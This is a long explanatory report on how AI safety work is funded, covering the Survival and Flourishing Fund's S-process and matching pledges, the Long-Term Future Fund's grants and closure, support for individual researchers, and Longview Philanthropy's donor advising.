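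In its announcement for the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes an algorithm that goes through the recommenders in succession and uses their marginal values to decide where each sum goes. The algorithm must account for what the other recommenders have given, since taking turns would otherwise make no difference. For example, if recommender B supports organization Y, recommender A can move $25,000 from Y to organization X. The recommenders do not have to guess what their colleagues will do, as separate donors often must.

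The example also shows how Tallinn's trust affects the outcome. If he moved $50,000 from B to A, B would have $50,000 and A would have $200,000. B's money would run out when X and Y each had $50,000. A would then fund X until X had $150,000 and split the remaining $50,000 equally between X and Y, so X would get $175,000 and Y $75,000.

### One keen recommender is enough

All of X's money in the original example came from A, so X would still have received $150,000 if B had thought it worthless. A panel that funded only projects that both recommenders valued at 3 or more would have rejected X.

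The fund says it generally wants to support projects that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than those that everyone would be excited to fund. Recommenders who oppose a grant can therefore try to change a colleague's mind or publicly disown the recommendation, but they cannot veto it. In 2025, at least two recommenders disowned a recommendation of $667,000 to a company called Ovelle Bio, but the recommendation stayed on the list.

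This rule gives unusual projects a better chance of funding, but it also helps bad ones. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member's view decides the outcome, even if that member is mistaken. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, gets worse as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who badly overrates a given project.

The fund partly offsets this with what it calls the synthetic mean recommender, a simulated participant whose curves are an average of everyone else's, weighted so that each person has equal influence. Suppose A and B both value the first dollar to a third organisation, Z, at 7. Neither ranks Z first, but with equal weights the averages are 6 for X, 6.5 for Y and 7 for Z, so the simulated recommender starts with Z. In 2025 its largest recommendation was $676,000 for FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit,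 more than twice what all the human recommenders together gave it from their own budgets.

### The 2025 round

The 2025 round had twelve recommenders, with six on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track, and three on the Fairness Track. The Freedom Track recommenders looked especially for ways to prevent AI from concentrating power, and the Fairness Track recommenders for ways to make AI benefit people who have little power. The previous round had the same structure, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

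| Group | Recommenders | Estimate beforehand | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6M–12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2M–4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2M–4M | $1.80M |
| Synthetic mean | simulated | none | $3.58M |
| Total | 12 | $10M–20M | $34.33M |

The total was far above the estimate, which is not unusual. None of the twelve rounds since late 2019 fell below its expected range, and one in 2023 totaled $21 million after an estimate of $10 million.

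The two specialised tracks had the same number of recommenders and the same expected budget, but the Freedom Track recommenders directed almost eight times as much money as those on the Fairness Track. On average, each Freedom Track recommender controlled about $4.7 million, compared with $2.5 million on the Main Track and $0.6 million on the Fairness Track. In the 2021 round that Mowshowitz described, the recommender with the most money directed only about twice as much as the one with the least.

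The gap probably has more to do with Tallinn's confidence in particular people than with freedom and fairness as causes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund notes that recommenders often funded projects outside their own track, and applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million, less than a third of what those aimed only at fairness received. The Freedom Track recommenders gave over $1 million to PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour, and $749,000 to a policy centre at RAND. The largest sums from the Fairness Track recommenders were $318,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy research group, and $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation.

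MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, shows how much an organisation's funding can depend on a few people. The round recommended $1.607 million for it, of which $1.561 million, or 97%, came from the Freedom Track. The Main Track contributed $46,000, and the Fairness Track and the synthetic mean contributed nothing. The Main Track's contribution may be small partly because two of its six recommenders, Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, lead MIRI. According to Mowshowitz's 2021 account, recommenders with a conflict of interest can answer questions about an organisation but cannot fund it. He also thought the rule mattered less than one might expect, because others can provide the money instead, as they did for MIRI.

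### Matching pledges

MIRI could collect most of that money only if others also donated. In 2025 the fund introduced matching pledges, which are promises to add a set amount for each dollar a grantee raises elsewhere, up to a limit. The fund pledged to match outside donations to MIRI one-to-one, up to $1.392 million, with a deadline of 31 December 2025. The remaining $215,000 was a Speculation Grant.

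Applicants decide whether to take part in matching, and choose their own rate and deadline. Depending on the rate, Tallinn gives between 25 cents and $4 for each dollar raised from others. Of the 29 organisations with pledges in 2025, 22 chose one to one. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose three to one, so it needed $90,000 from others to collect its full $270,000. FAR AI chose 25 cents and needed almost $2.9 million to collect $719,000. The pledges totalled $8.83 million, about a quarter of all the funding recommended, and grantees would have had to raise around $15.4 million to claim it all.

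A grantee might accept such a hard condition because the algorithm rates applicants who opt in higher, since it counts the good that the outside money would do as well as Tallinn's. A low rate brings in more outside money for each of his dollars, so it should help the applicant most, but it also makes it more likely that some of the pledge will go unclaimed.

*Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* says the Survival and Flourishing Fund wants the programme to broaden the sources of funding for causes it supports, encourage other donors and give those donors some say in a grantee's budget. These aims are sensible in a field with few large donors, but how far a pledge achieves them depends on whether it changes what other people give. If MIRI's supporters would have donated $1.4 million anyway, the pledge did not increase their giving, and Tallinn could have made an ordinary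 grant. If some of them gave more because each dollar was matched, MIRI gained, though perhaps at the expense of other charities they would have supported.

The condition also makes the recommenders' task harder, because they must estimate how much outside money will arrive and how useful it will be. One recommender in the 2026 round thought most colleagues did not really understand how the pledges worked. The organisers had explained the details only at the very end, and he expected several colleagues had left the settings at defaults that might be systematically wrong.

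### The 2026 round

The fund planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. Of this, $14 million to $28 million was for the three existing tracks, again with twelve recommenders. The rest was for three new theme rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2 million to $4 million and separate recommenders. Up to a third of the money might go to causes other than AI safety, although the fund connects all three themes to AI. For example, it argues that people with enhanced intelligence could better keep pace with AI, and that how humans treat animals now may shape how AI systems treat all sentient life.

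Around 200 proposals reached the main recommenders, up from about 120 the year before. The application deadline was 22 April. The fund expected to announce the main recommendations in September and pay those grants by the end of the year. It expected to announce the theme results by the end of November. Speculators approved over $8 million in April and May for projects that could not wait. Manifund's November forecast of $64 million for the fund's AI safety giving in 2026 suggests that the fund will again exceed its own estimate.

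### What applicants learn to do

Mowshowitz argued in 2021 that the procedure rewards applicants who ask for a lot of money, because of the shape of the curves. Suppose an applicant's first dollar is worth 10, and a recommender's money runs out when the next dollar anywhere is worth 5. If the applicant asks for $100,000 and the recommender draws a straight line to zero at that amount, the applicant gets only $50,000, the point where the line reaches 5. With a credible plan for spending $400,000, the same applicant gets $200,000. Recommenders can correct for this by bending the curve, but Mowshowitz thought they had not come close to doing so fully.

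He also observed that applicants did better if their work fitted a familiar story about impact and if they knew insiders, but not so closely that it created a conflict of interest. Past funding made future funding easier to get, as long as the organisation had spent the money. This put pressure on small groups to grow and gave them little reason to close once their work was done.

Some of his advice reflected how much money there was at the time. None of the recommenders in that round would have given away the entire budget if it had been theirs alone, so an applicant mainly needed to convince one of them that its work was better than nothing. By July 2026 money had become scarce. Mowshowitz wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that he would have been happy to see his choices receive vastly more than the round could provide. Being among a recommender's favourites matters more when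 money is scarce, but larger requests still bring in more money. If the recommender in the example stopped at a value of 8 instead of 5, the two requests would bring $20,000 and $80,000, still a fourfold difference.

### Complaints from the 2026 recommenders

The most detailed criticism of the fund is *SFF is very suboptimal*, by one of the six Main Track recommenders of 2026, whom a colleague calls Zach in the comments. He published it before the round had ended. He liked the basic idea of the S-process but thought the fund carried it out badly. He still considered the fund clearly better than nothing, and guessed that its grants achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget.

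Much of the trouble came from a lack of time. The organisers told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but the required tasks alone took much longer. For one task, he had an hour to score his interest in 150 to 200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. The applications were so long that he thought he had not read any in full, and recommenders often relied on AI summaries. In a round the size of 2025's, a recommender directs about $2.6 million on average, or roughly $85,000 for each of the 30 hours, including meetings.

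The software made this harder. Zach reported many bugs, including one that deleted his notes, and found it hard to move between applications. He also thought colleagues' curves did not always reflect their views. One experienced recommender had drawn every curve to reach zero by $1.7 million, implying that no organisation could usefully spend more. After Zach questioned this, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. Someone from the same round replied that they might be the recommender described and that the numbers had made more sense in context, but endorsed the whole post.

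Zach's other main objection was the five-month wait between the application deadline and the decisions. A project may need a year's funding before it can start or hire, and its plans can change while it waits. He also thought recommenders paid too little attention to how soon an applicant would run out of money and to the risk of displacing grants from Good Ventures.

In the comments, the organisers, who work for Survival and Flourishing Corp, corrected several of Zach's points. Staff had written the short proposal names that he blamed on AI. Recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and they could divide the work by claiming proposals in the software. The Speculation Grant request was part of the main application form, and applicants could skip the question about urgency. The organisers did interview users, though Zach had supposed otherwise. They also found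 in their records that the software had reverted one of his notes to an earlier version and cut three short, and they offered to send him the missing text.

They also defended the long application, arguing that a shorter form would attract more careless proposals, which would compete with the serious ones for attention. One commenter, who was used to US National Institutes of Health applications that can exceed 100 pages, had found the fund's form much easier. But the length saves recommenders time only if it discourages weak applicants more than strong ones. Zach believed that it also put off promising projects, and the organisers agreed that they needed to improve applicants' experience.

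These corrections weaken some of Zach's examples but leave his main complaints about workload and delay largely intact. The organisers said the required work was the same as in 2025, apart from the extra proposals to skim. Mowshowitz, who had more experience than most, found the specific criticisms valid. He has consistently spent more than 30 hours on a round, sometimes several times that, and he thought the process "was clearly breaking down" with over 200 applications. Better tools, including AI tools, had helped, and his overall view was still positive. He and Zach had hopes for a new platform that Habryka was building for several funders, and Mowshowitz had agreed to work for it as a paid evaluator. That gives him some reason to stress the older fund's faults, but he also says he wants that fund to improve.

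### An S-process or a standing foundation?

Zach blames most of these problems on execution. In *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, he asked whether a donor should use such a process at all, or instead give the money to a foundation with permanent staff, set its overall direction and intervene only when it seems to be making a mistake. He did not decide which was better, and published some of Habryka's answers alongside his own points.

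The fund keeps some institutional memory between rounds. Three to six of the six to twelve recommenders usually return, and the 30 to 40 Speculators and the paid staff stay on. The published names support this: Mowshowitz, Irene Solaiman and Nell Watson served in both 2024 and 2025. Zach's claim that the fund had no institutional memory because it assembled a new group every year was therefore an overstatement, as someone familiar with the fund pointed out in the comments. Still, none of the returning members has the job of following a particular grantee from one year to the next, whereas a foundation can keep the same person responsible for a grantee for years. Habryka thought an S-process could do much better than Coefficient Giving at institutional memory, though he admitted that this was largely unproven.

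Foundations can also discuss sensitive projects in private, and their programme officers can offer an organisation money if it promises to do something or stop doing it. Recommenders can make the same request, but they have less influence because the organisation does not know how much money they will control this year or whether they will return next year. Whether this is a weakness depends on the quality of the funder's advice. Grantees who worry about one donor's influence over the field may prefer a funder with less power to steer them.

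Another commenter pointed out that a foundation can decide that a project should exist and then look for people to carry it out. A recommender hired for three months cannot easily do this. Someone who had tried it in reproductive genetics said that each such grant takes days or even months of work, much of which is wasted if no funder has promised a budget. Speculators can do some of this work, but their budgets are small for fields such as biology, where one project may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The fund tried to fill this gap in 2024 by setting up an Initiative Committee, which makes grants without waiting for applications.

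The two men disagreed most about which system gives the donor more honest advice. Habryka argued that an S-process protects donors from people who are better at persuasion than at useful work. Colleagues at a foundation share a reputation, so they have a reason to agree in front of the donor and cover up each other's mistakes. Recommenders come from outside, hold different views of the world, and criticise each other's evaluations in front of the donor. Zach was not convinced, because recommenders also compete for the donor's money and so have a strong reason to tell him what he wants to hear. He thought this pressure was probably stronger than at a foundation, where the donor is less involved. Habryka has a personal interest in the question, since his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, builds software for this kind of grantmaking and was recommended for $1.3 million in the 2025 round.

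His argument is plausible, but it assumes that several recommenders know enough about an application to challenge each other. If twelve recommenders each form an opinion on the required 50 of 200 proposals, a proposal gets three opinions on average, and some of those will be based on a summary.

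## The Long-Term Future Fund and grants to individual researchers

From 2017 until it closed in August 2026, the Long-Term Future Fund was an obvious place to apply for a small grant, such as $30,000 for six months of research. A process with twelve evaluators and a five-month wait is poorly suited to a request of that size. The fund pooled donations of any amount from anyone, and a small group of managers decided how to spend the money. Grants mostly ranged from $5,000 to $200,000 and went to individuals and new projects. The fund belonged to EA Funds, which runs four pooled funds for supporters of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. The Long-Term Future Fund also paid for work on pandemics and other threats to humanity's future, but in its last years most of the money went to AI.

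Over its lifetime, the Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. Coefficient Giving's two-year support for Redwood Research alone is twice that amount.

### Scores and a moving threshold

Asya Bergal chaired the fund from 2021 to 2023. Her *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) describes replacing three fixed rounds a year with a form that anyone could fill in at any time. She thought this brought in good projects that other funders never saw.

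Each application went to a lead evaluator, who weighed the benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold, which rose when money was short. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), managers Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh ranked six months of real applications by score and worked out how far down the list the fund could go with various budgets. They then invented typical grants for each budget.

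| Money for six months | Threshold | A grant that this budget would add |
|---|---|---|
| $1M | above 2.9 | Four months' stipend for a physics doctoral student moving into AI safety ($7,500) |
| $5M | 2.5 | Nine months' support for a machine learning graduate working with a senior researcher ($75,000) |
| $7.5M | 2.0 | A year for a computer scientist whose earlier grant had produced little ($85,000) |
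| $10M | below 2.0 | Travel for a student to present a paper that the managers did not think important ($2,000) |

Suppose the lead evaluator gives the machine learning graduate a 4, and two colleagues give 2.5 and 1.5. The average of 2.67 would have been enough for a grant in early 2023, when the threshold was 2.5, but not that August, when it was 2.9. If the lead evaluator had given a 5, the average would have been 3.0, enough at either time. If all three had given a mildly positive 2.5, the graduate would not have received the grant in August.

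The scores were rough. Managers tried to judge whether a grant would reach the threshold and took less care over applications clearly above or below it, so a 4 did not mean that a grant was twice as good as a 2. Most applications had only one evaluator, with Bergal giving a second opinion, so averaging scores mattered mainly in difficult cases.

Some of those cases went to a vote. Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people interested in AI safety, asked for $99,330. The lead evaluator strongly supported the grant, but two managers who had studied it closely thought it fell short. Critics worried that the group ran too many projects and that mediocre websites would put newcomers off the field, but the grant passed. In the fund's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues explain that the fund leaned towards a grant when one manager was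 very excited and the others were neutral. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also favours enthusiasm over consensus, but at the Long-Term Future Fund colleagues could outvote the enthusiast.

### Rapid growth and decline

| Period | Grants paid | Total paid | Average per month | Share of applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | $1.3M | $0.11M | 16% |
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.16M | $0.76M | 37% |
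| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.36M | $0.49M | 19% |

The second row comes from *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The second and third rows together cover 27 months in which the fund made more than half of all its grants and spent half its money. Average monthly payments fell by about a third after April 2023. The acceptance rates are less exact than they look. Bergal counts 263 grants from 878 applications for March 2022 to March 2023, which is 30%, although that year falls entirely within the period with the 37% rate.

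Much of the early growth depended on Coefficient Giving, which had historically provided about 40% of the fund's money. Bergal worked at Coefficient Giving while she chaired the fund, and her supervisor there sat on the board of the charity that housed it. In 2022 and 2023, Coefficient Giving also covered the whole operating budget of EA Funds, about $700,000 a year. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, ending the FTX Future Fund, another large funder of the field. Afterwards, Coefficient Giving and Parikh, who ran EA Funds, both became keener on a visibly independent grantmaker. Parikh explained in *EA Funds organisational update* (2023) that they hoped this would make small projects less reliant on one funder and people in the field more willing to disagree with Coefficient Giving.

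Bergal stepped down as chair, and Coefficient Giving replaced its fixed grants with a pledge to give $2 for every $1 from others, up to $3.5 million over six months. Parikh expected the public to give about $120,000 a month. The match would bring that to $360,000 a month, but the managers thought they could usefully spend $1 million. Closing the gap would have taken another $213,000 a month in donations. Donors gave much more than Parikh expected, contributing $1.75 million in about four months and using up the match by 21 December 2023.

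During those months two of every three matched dollars still came from Coefficient Giving, a larger share than before, but other donors now determined how much the fund received. The separation reduced Coefficient Giving's influence over the managers more than it reduced the managers' need for its money, and no donor of similar size replaced it. The Long-Term Future Fund had wanted well over $1 million a month in 2023, but by late 2024 it was appealing for that much a year.

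### Part-time managers, delays and missing reports

The fund relied on people who worked in AI safety and evaluated grants for three to ten hours a week. In principle this gave it better judgement than full-time grantmakers would have. But managers kept leaving to concentrate on their main jobs, and it was hard to replace them. Bergal was not convinced that people doing good research should spend time on grants. She thought that accepting applications at any time had made the workload worse, because managers could no longer plan around a few busy weeks, and that the fund had turned from a lively forum into a "solitary grantmaking machine". In mid-2023 EA Funds had one full-time employee, Parikh.

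Applicants to the Long-Term Future Fund waited a median of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023, but some waited far longer. One applicant commented on the fund's April 2023 report that two emails over four months had gone unanswered, and the fund apologised. Another commenter said that dealing with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to shut down AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field.

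A former manager raised a different objection in the comments on Bergal's post, arguing that busy managers with little supervision had too much power and that the money moved mainly within existing social circles. The former manager wanted the fund to hire people with more time and less expertise. The criticism is plausible, since a manager with five hours a week will find it quicker to trust a friend's opinion of an applicant than to investigate a stranger.

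Donors also learned less about the grants as the fund grew. Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports explaining managers' choices and let grantees ask to stay off the public list. Of the 327 grantees in the second row of the table, 52 asked to stay off the list, and they had received a total of $1.41 million. Bergal accepted that outsiders would learn less because she wanted managers to spend their time making more good grants. The report covering the period to March 2024 appears to be the last of its kind.

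### The closure and what replaced the fund

In July 2025 EA Funds merged into the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that had created it. Parikh gave several reasons for closing the Long-Term Future Fund a year later. Other funders had set up large programmes for the same kinds of work, and the managers had better uses for their time. The grants he was most excited about, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to politics, also created the most legal risk for the Centre, and he found himself avoiding some of them. In *Closing the LTFF*, he wrote that he chose not to pass on the fund's name because he thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people.

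The fund's last balance suggests that a lack of money was no longer its main problem. It gave about a quarter of its remaining money, around $1 million, to its successor as a seed grant, so it must have had about $4 million before the grant. That is roughly four times the yearly amount it described in late 2024 as arguably the minimum for its work. The managers are directing most of the rest through Lightcone Commons, the shared platform that Habryka started.

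The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, is meant to correct the most obvious faults. It has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis, and it promises quarterly public reports, the first by the end of 2026. Its emphasis is also different. EA Funds argues that the field now has plenty of courses and fellowships but too few organisations to employ people, and that a first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot project happens. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, evaluated the old fund in 2023 and then relied on it, but had not yet evaluated the new one when it wrote *Effective Altruism Funds: Transformative AI Fund*.

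Some of the old managers also work for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which they launched in December 2023. It supports only AI work and was meant for donors outside effective altruism, such as people in technology companies who worry about AI but have no time to investigate projects. *Introducing the AI Risk Mitigation Fund* (AI Risk Mitigation Fund, 2023) lists the fund's aims as technical research, policy and new talent. At first the fund had roughly the same staff as the older fund and expected many of the same applicants. It warned donors that their gifts would probably free some of the older fund's money for other causes, such as biosecurity. It later looked for projects itself, especially in information security. The fund says on its website that it is making grants and will soon announce them, but the examples it lists are grants that its team made for the older fund.

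BlueDot Impact has become the largest source of very small grants. In 2024, it reimbursed some project costs for people on its courses, and its first 77 rapid grants totaled just over $50,000, mostly for computing. Its grantmaking expanded quickly in 2026. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists 1,359 rapid grants worth $4.3 million, averaging about $3,200 each. That is more grants than the Long-Term Future Fund made in nine years. BlueDot has also made 84 career transition grants, averaging $63,000, to people moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity.

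### What a grant to one researcher pays for

Independent researchers in this field usually live on stipends. The Long-Term Future Fund estimated that a year of one person's work cost about $100,000. Many of its grants covered only two to six months. They often paid for mechanistic interpretability, which is research into what the internal parts of a neural network do, or for study to prepare for such research.

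Other grants had narrower purposes. Joshua Clymer received $1,500 to rent computer chips for his first technical project, a test of whether AI models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also do so on hard ones, which they often do not. Cole Wyeth received $50,000 for a year of a doctorate, about two thirds of it for tuition. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas each received $14,880 for research they had already finished. John Wentworth received $200,000, the largest grant among the public examples in the May 2023 to March 2024 report, for a year of research on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds will tend to divide the world into the same basic concepts. If that is true, researchers might be able to find human concepts inside an AI system and use them to direct it.

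Wentworth also appears on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's public list for 2025, with $258,000, as do David Lorell, who works with him, with $230,000, and James Payor, with $202,000. These sums are closer to a professional salary plus costs than to a student's stipend.

Paying a person is legally harder than paying a charity. In the United States, a gift to a private individual earns the donor no tax deduction, and donor-advised funds generally cannot pay individuals at all. A fiscal sponsor solves both problems because it is a charity and checks that the work serves a charitable purpose before paying the researcher. The Long-Term Future Fund paid $121,575 through a sponsor called Ashgro to Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI risk. His stipend was $71,000 of this, and the rest covered contractors and other costs. FAR AI, a research nonprofit, administered a $40,000 grant to two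 researchers who wanted to turn blog posts into academic papers.

BlueDot Impact pays individuals directly. *Career Transition Grants* describes the money as a fellowship grant that creates no employment or contractor relationship, and recipients must work out their own tax.

### Early bets and independence

Small grants let a funder try out many people and learn who is good. Miles is the fund's favourite example. The fund was his first significant funder, when others doubted the value of explaining AI risk outside papers and long blog posts. His videos now typically reach 100,000 to 200,000 viewers. The fund also gave early grants to Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI abilities to policymakers, and to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers.

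Such a strategy can work even if most grants achieve little. The fund's average grant in 2023 and 2024 was about $38,000. If one in ten grantees enters the field instead of doing something else, each additional researcher costs about $380,000. That is a good price for someone who works on AI safety for ten years, but a poor one for someone who leaves after a year or would have found another way into the field.

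The fund's evidence is not enough to tell which is more common. Its payout reports describe outcomes for a few grants that managers found interesting. Gabriel Mukobi, for example, received $40,680 towards a master's degree at Stanford. He published several papers, finished early and was admitted to four of the six doctoral programmes he applied to. But he already had perfect grades and had led Stanford's AI alignment group, so he might well have done much of this without the grant. Zhang suggests thinking of promising junior people in the field and searching for their names together with the fund's. This would find grantees who succeeded but miss those who left, and it would not show how many of the successes needed the money.

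The other main argument is independence. AI companies pay for a large part of technical safety research, and researchers who hope to work for one may hesitate to criticise it. The fund argued that someone should pay for experts outside the companies, and that most other large funders have investments in AI companies or friends who run them. It admitted that its own grants were far too small to balance the companies' influence.

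Research on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating the jumbled signals inside a language model into parts people can understand, shows the promise of independent work but also the limits of the argument for it. Logan Smith received $40,000 every six months for two years, and he and Hoagy Cunningham published results with the method around the same time as Anthropic. Zhang counted this research, by independents and by Anthropic, among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher who read his draft disagreed, and thought only Anthropic's version gave others enough reason to build on it. Zhang also believed that Anthropic later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on the method. Those hires would be a success if the grants were meant to bring people into the field, but not if they were meant to keep critics outside the companies.

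### Insecurity, supervision and the alternatives

A stipend of a few months gives a researcher little time to work before having to look for the next one. Whether they get it can depend as much on the fund's finances as on their work. Zhang wrote that a typical borderline applicant, a recent graduate of a leading university with a fairly ordinary proposal, would have been just above the funding threshold before November 2022 and a bit below it by the following summer. Slow decisions can also drive away the applicants with the best alternatives, since those who cannot wait may, as EA Funds acknowledges, take a safer job or start a doctorate.

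Working alone can also harm the research, because an independent researcher may have no supervisor or manager to notice a dead end. When the fund managers considered Mukobi's application, they saw one advantage of a master's degree over independent research as the university's greater social support and better protection for mental health. Wentworth planned to address weak feedback by developing products based on his theory, so that failures in practice would show him where it was wrong, but few beginners could design such a test.

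BlueDot deals with this problem by supervising its grantees more closely. People on career transition grants must work full-time, send weekly updates and regularly discuss their progress with a staff member. They return unspent money if they find a job. BlueDot generally does not pay for master's degrees or doctorates, because it thinks most people have more direct routes into useful work. The Long-Term Future Fund had often paid for degrees, including $115,000 towards one anonymous grantee's master's at New York University.

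Fellowships also provide a mentor, colleagues and a defined project. Zhang welcomed their growth and wrote that the experience of being one of the fund's grantees could "often be quite poor". In late 2024 he expected the fund to support fewer beginners and more people who were well into a career or had finished a training programme. Fellowships had not removed the need for individual grants, however. More than two thirds of the participants in a typical MATS group applied to the fund afterwards, many with strong applications, for money to continue their research while they looked for jobs.

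For beginners, a fellowship now looks like the better first step, since it offers what they most lack. The case for individual grants is stronger for people who can already do good research and have an idea that no mentor or employer wants to pursue, as long as someone checks their work. It is also stronger when the grant is long enough for them to finish. Few people fit this description, and judging them takes more expertise than judging a student's application. The Long-Term Future Fund had people with that expertise but could not persuade them to stay.

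## Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge: advising wealthy donors

People with millions to give often want more say than donors to the Long-Term Future Fund had, but they don't have the staff to investigate grants themselves. Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, both charities, advise such donors for free. Unlike a foundation, which can approve grants from its own money, an adviser has to persuade a client who can refuse. Its influence comes from its research, the client's trust and the people it can introduce to the client.

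Longview looks for clients who are already rich and might take an interest in preventing catastrophes, while Founders Pledge signs up entrepreneurs who may become rich later and who can support any cause they like.

### From the first call to a grant

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018 to advise donors on the dangers of AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Its main clients give more than $1 million a year. In 2025 it added a simpler service for people who want to give over $100,000 a year to AI safety and already accept the case for it. Staff hold an introductory call and suggest grants that suit the donor's interests, country and profession.

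Longview gives larger donors much more help. It teaches them about the risks, introduces them to experts and other philanthropists, and works out a giving strategy with them. Some of the teaching happens at dinners and retreats. At one closed-door summit in New Jersey in October 2025, philanthropists met with nuclear experts for two days, according to Longterm Wiki's *Community*.

The next step is to recommend particular grants. Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes a long list of projects that its researchers and outside experts put forward. For each of the most promising projects, staff ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, why it might fail and what would happen without Longview's recommendation. They then settle the remaining questions, agree on a final budget and write down predictions about the results. Longview recommends the grant if at least two staff members consider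 it exceptional.

The client receives a written report that includes the strongest argument against the grant and staff's probabilities for the main outcomes. If the client agrees, Longview checks the organisation's governance and legal registration. The client can then pay from a foundation or a donor-advised fund. Longview's staff later ask whether the grant did as well as they expected and whether they would make it again, and they investigate again before any renewal.

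### Who pays for the free advice

Other donors cover Longview's running costs. EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* names Martin and Tom Crowley, Justin Rockefeller, Coefficient Giving and several others. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving made a general grant of $4 million and, in October 2024, another of almost $16 million, which was for operating costs according to the grant page. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, has therefore paid for much of Longview's work to find other funders.

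To protect its independence, Longview takes no donations from frontier AI companies, their founders, their board members or foundations that those people control, according to its *About* page. Donors also cannot direct or approve its evaluations. The donation rule does not mention investors or ordinary employees, so Longview could still accept money from Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and from staff at AI companies.

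### The pooled funds

Clients who don't want to choose each grant can give to one of Longview's funds and let its staff decide. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor suggest in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) that wealthy donors consider letting others direct much of their giving.

In late 2024, Longview opened the Frontier AI Fund, a private fund that pays for research, engineering, advocacy and training. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, it raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. This is an average of about $617,000 per organisation, roughly 16 times the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in 2023 and 2024.

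Longview has published more about grants from its Emerging Challenges Fund, which was open to everyone. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy*, a largely machine-written reference page, lists $220,000 in 2023 for a project at the Alignment Research Center that tested what AI models could do. The fund also gave $110,000 to two Harvard researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks. In 2024, more than half of the fund's money went to groups working on the European Union's code of practice for AI companies.

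In 2025 Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund made six grants from $1.5 million given by 2,171 donors. Some grantees trained people for government jobs in AI policy or arranged talks between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Others tested whether AI could help someone make biological weapons. Longview says the policy grants are meant to build governments' capacity to deal with frontier AI.

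The Digital Minds Fund, called the Digital Sentience Fund in 2025, supports research on whether AI systems could be conscious and how people should treat them. Its 2026 call offered up to $2 million per project, as well as fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year, according to the listing *Longview Digital Minds*. One commenter on the EA Forum endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but not this one. He expected it to fund a loose mixture of studies, but he wanted researchers to start from the long-term future and work back to what would improve it.

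The fund's manager replied that he shared this goal and considered broader research and recruitment some of the best ways to reach it. The commenter doubted that people who joined the field to study today's chatbots would later move to questions about the far future. Another reader thought society would settle those questions politically, so the field first needed a community with a reputation for good research. Few people work on the subject yet, so there is little evidence about what recruits go on to study.

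### What Longview's total counts

Longview has grown quickly. It directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, and the total on its website then rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Two people made its AI grants in early 2025, while its staff page listed ten in its AI programme by the end of November 2026.

That total appears to cover all the money Longview has directed to AI risk since 2018. Longterm Wiki gives the $89 million as the AI share of more than $140 million for all causes. The rise of $177 million in six months is almost three times what Longview directed in all of 2025, but some of it may belong to the previous year if the website was out of date in December. A few very large gifts could also explain much of the increase, so doubling it would be a poor forecast for the full year.

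The money Longview directs belongs to its clients and the donors to its funds, and much of it probably never passes through Longview's accounts. Its American charity made about $455,000 in grants to five recipients in 2024, according to Impala's *LONGVIEW PHILANTHROPY USA INC*. That is a small fraction of what Longview directed that year, though its British charity may have paid out more. Longview does not publish a list of its clients with the sums they gave, so outsiders cannot tell how much came from new donors rather than people who already supported AI safety.

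Gifts of the same size can reflect very different amounts of influence by Longview. Suppose two clients each give $1 million on its advice, and each gift does 13 points of good. Without the advice, one would have given the money to a weaker AI safety group and done 10 points of good, and the other would have given it to a wealthy university and done 1 point. Longview can record $1 million in both cases, but its advice added 3 points in the first and 12 in the second.

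### The exit pledge

Founders Pledge tries to influence donors before they have the money. It began in 2015 as an offshoot of Founders Forum, a network of technology entrepreneurs. Open Philanthropy's *Founders Pledge* explains that each member promises to give away a chosen share of their personal earnings from an exit, usually the sale of their company. According to EA Funds, the promise is legally binding.

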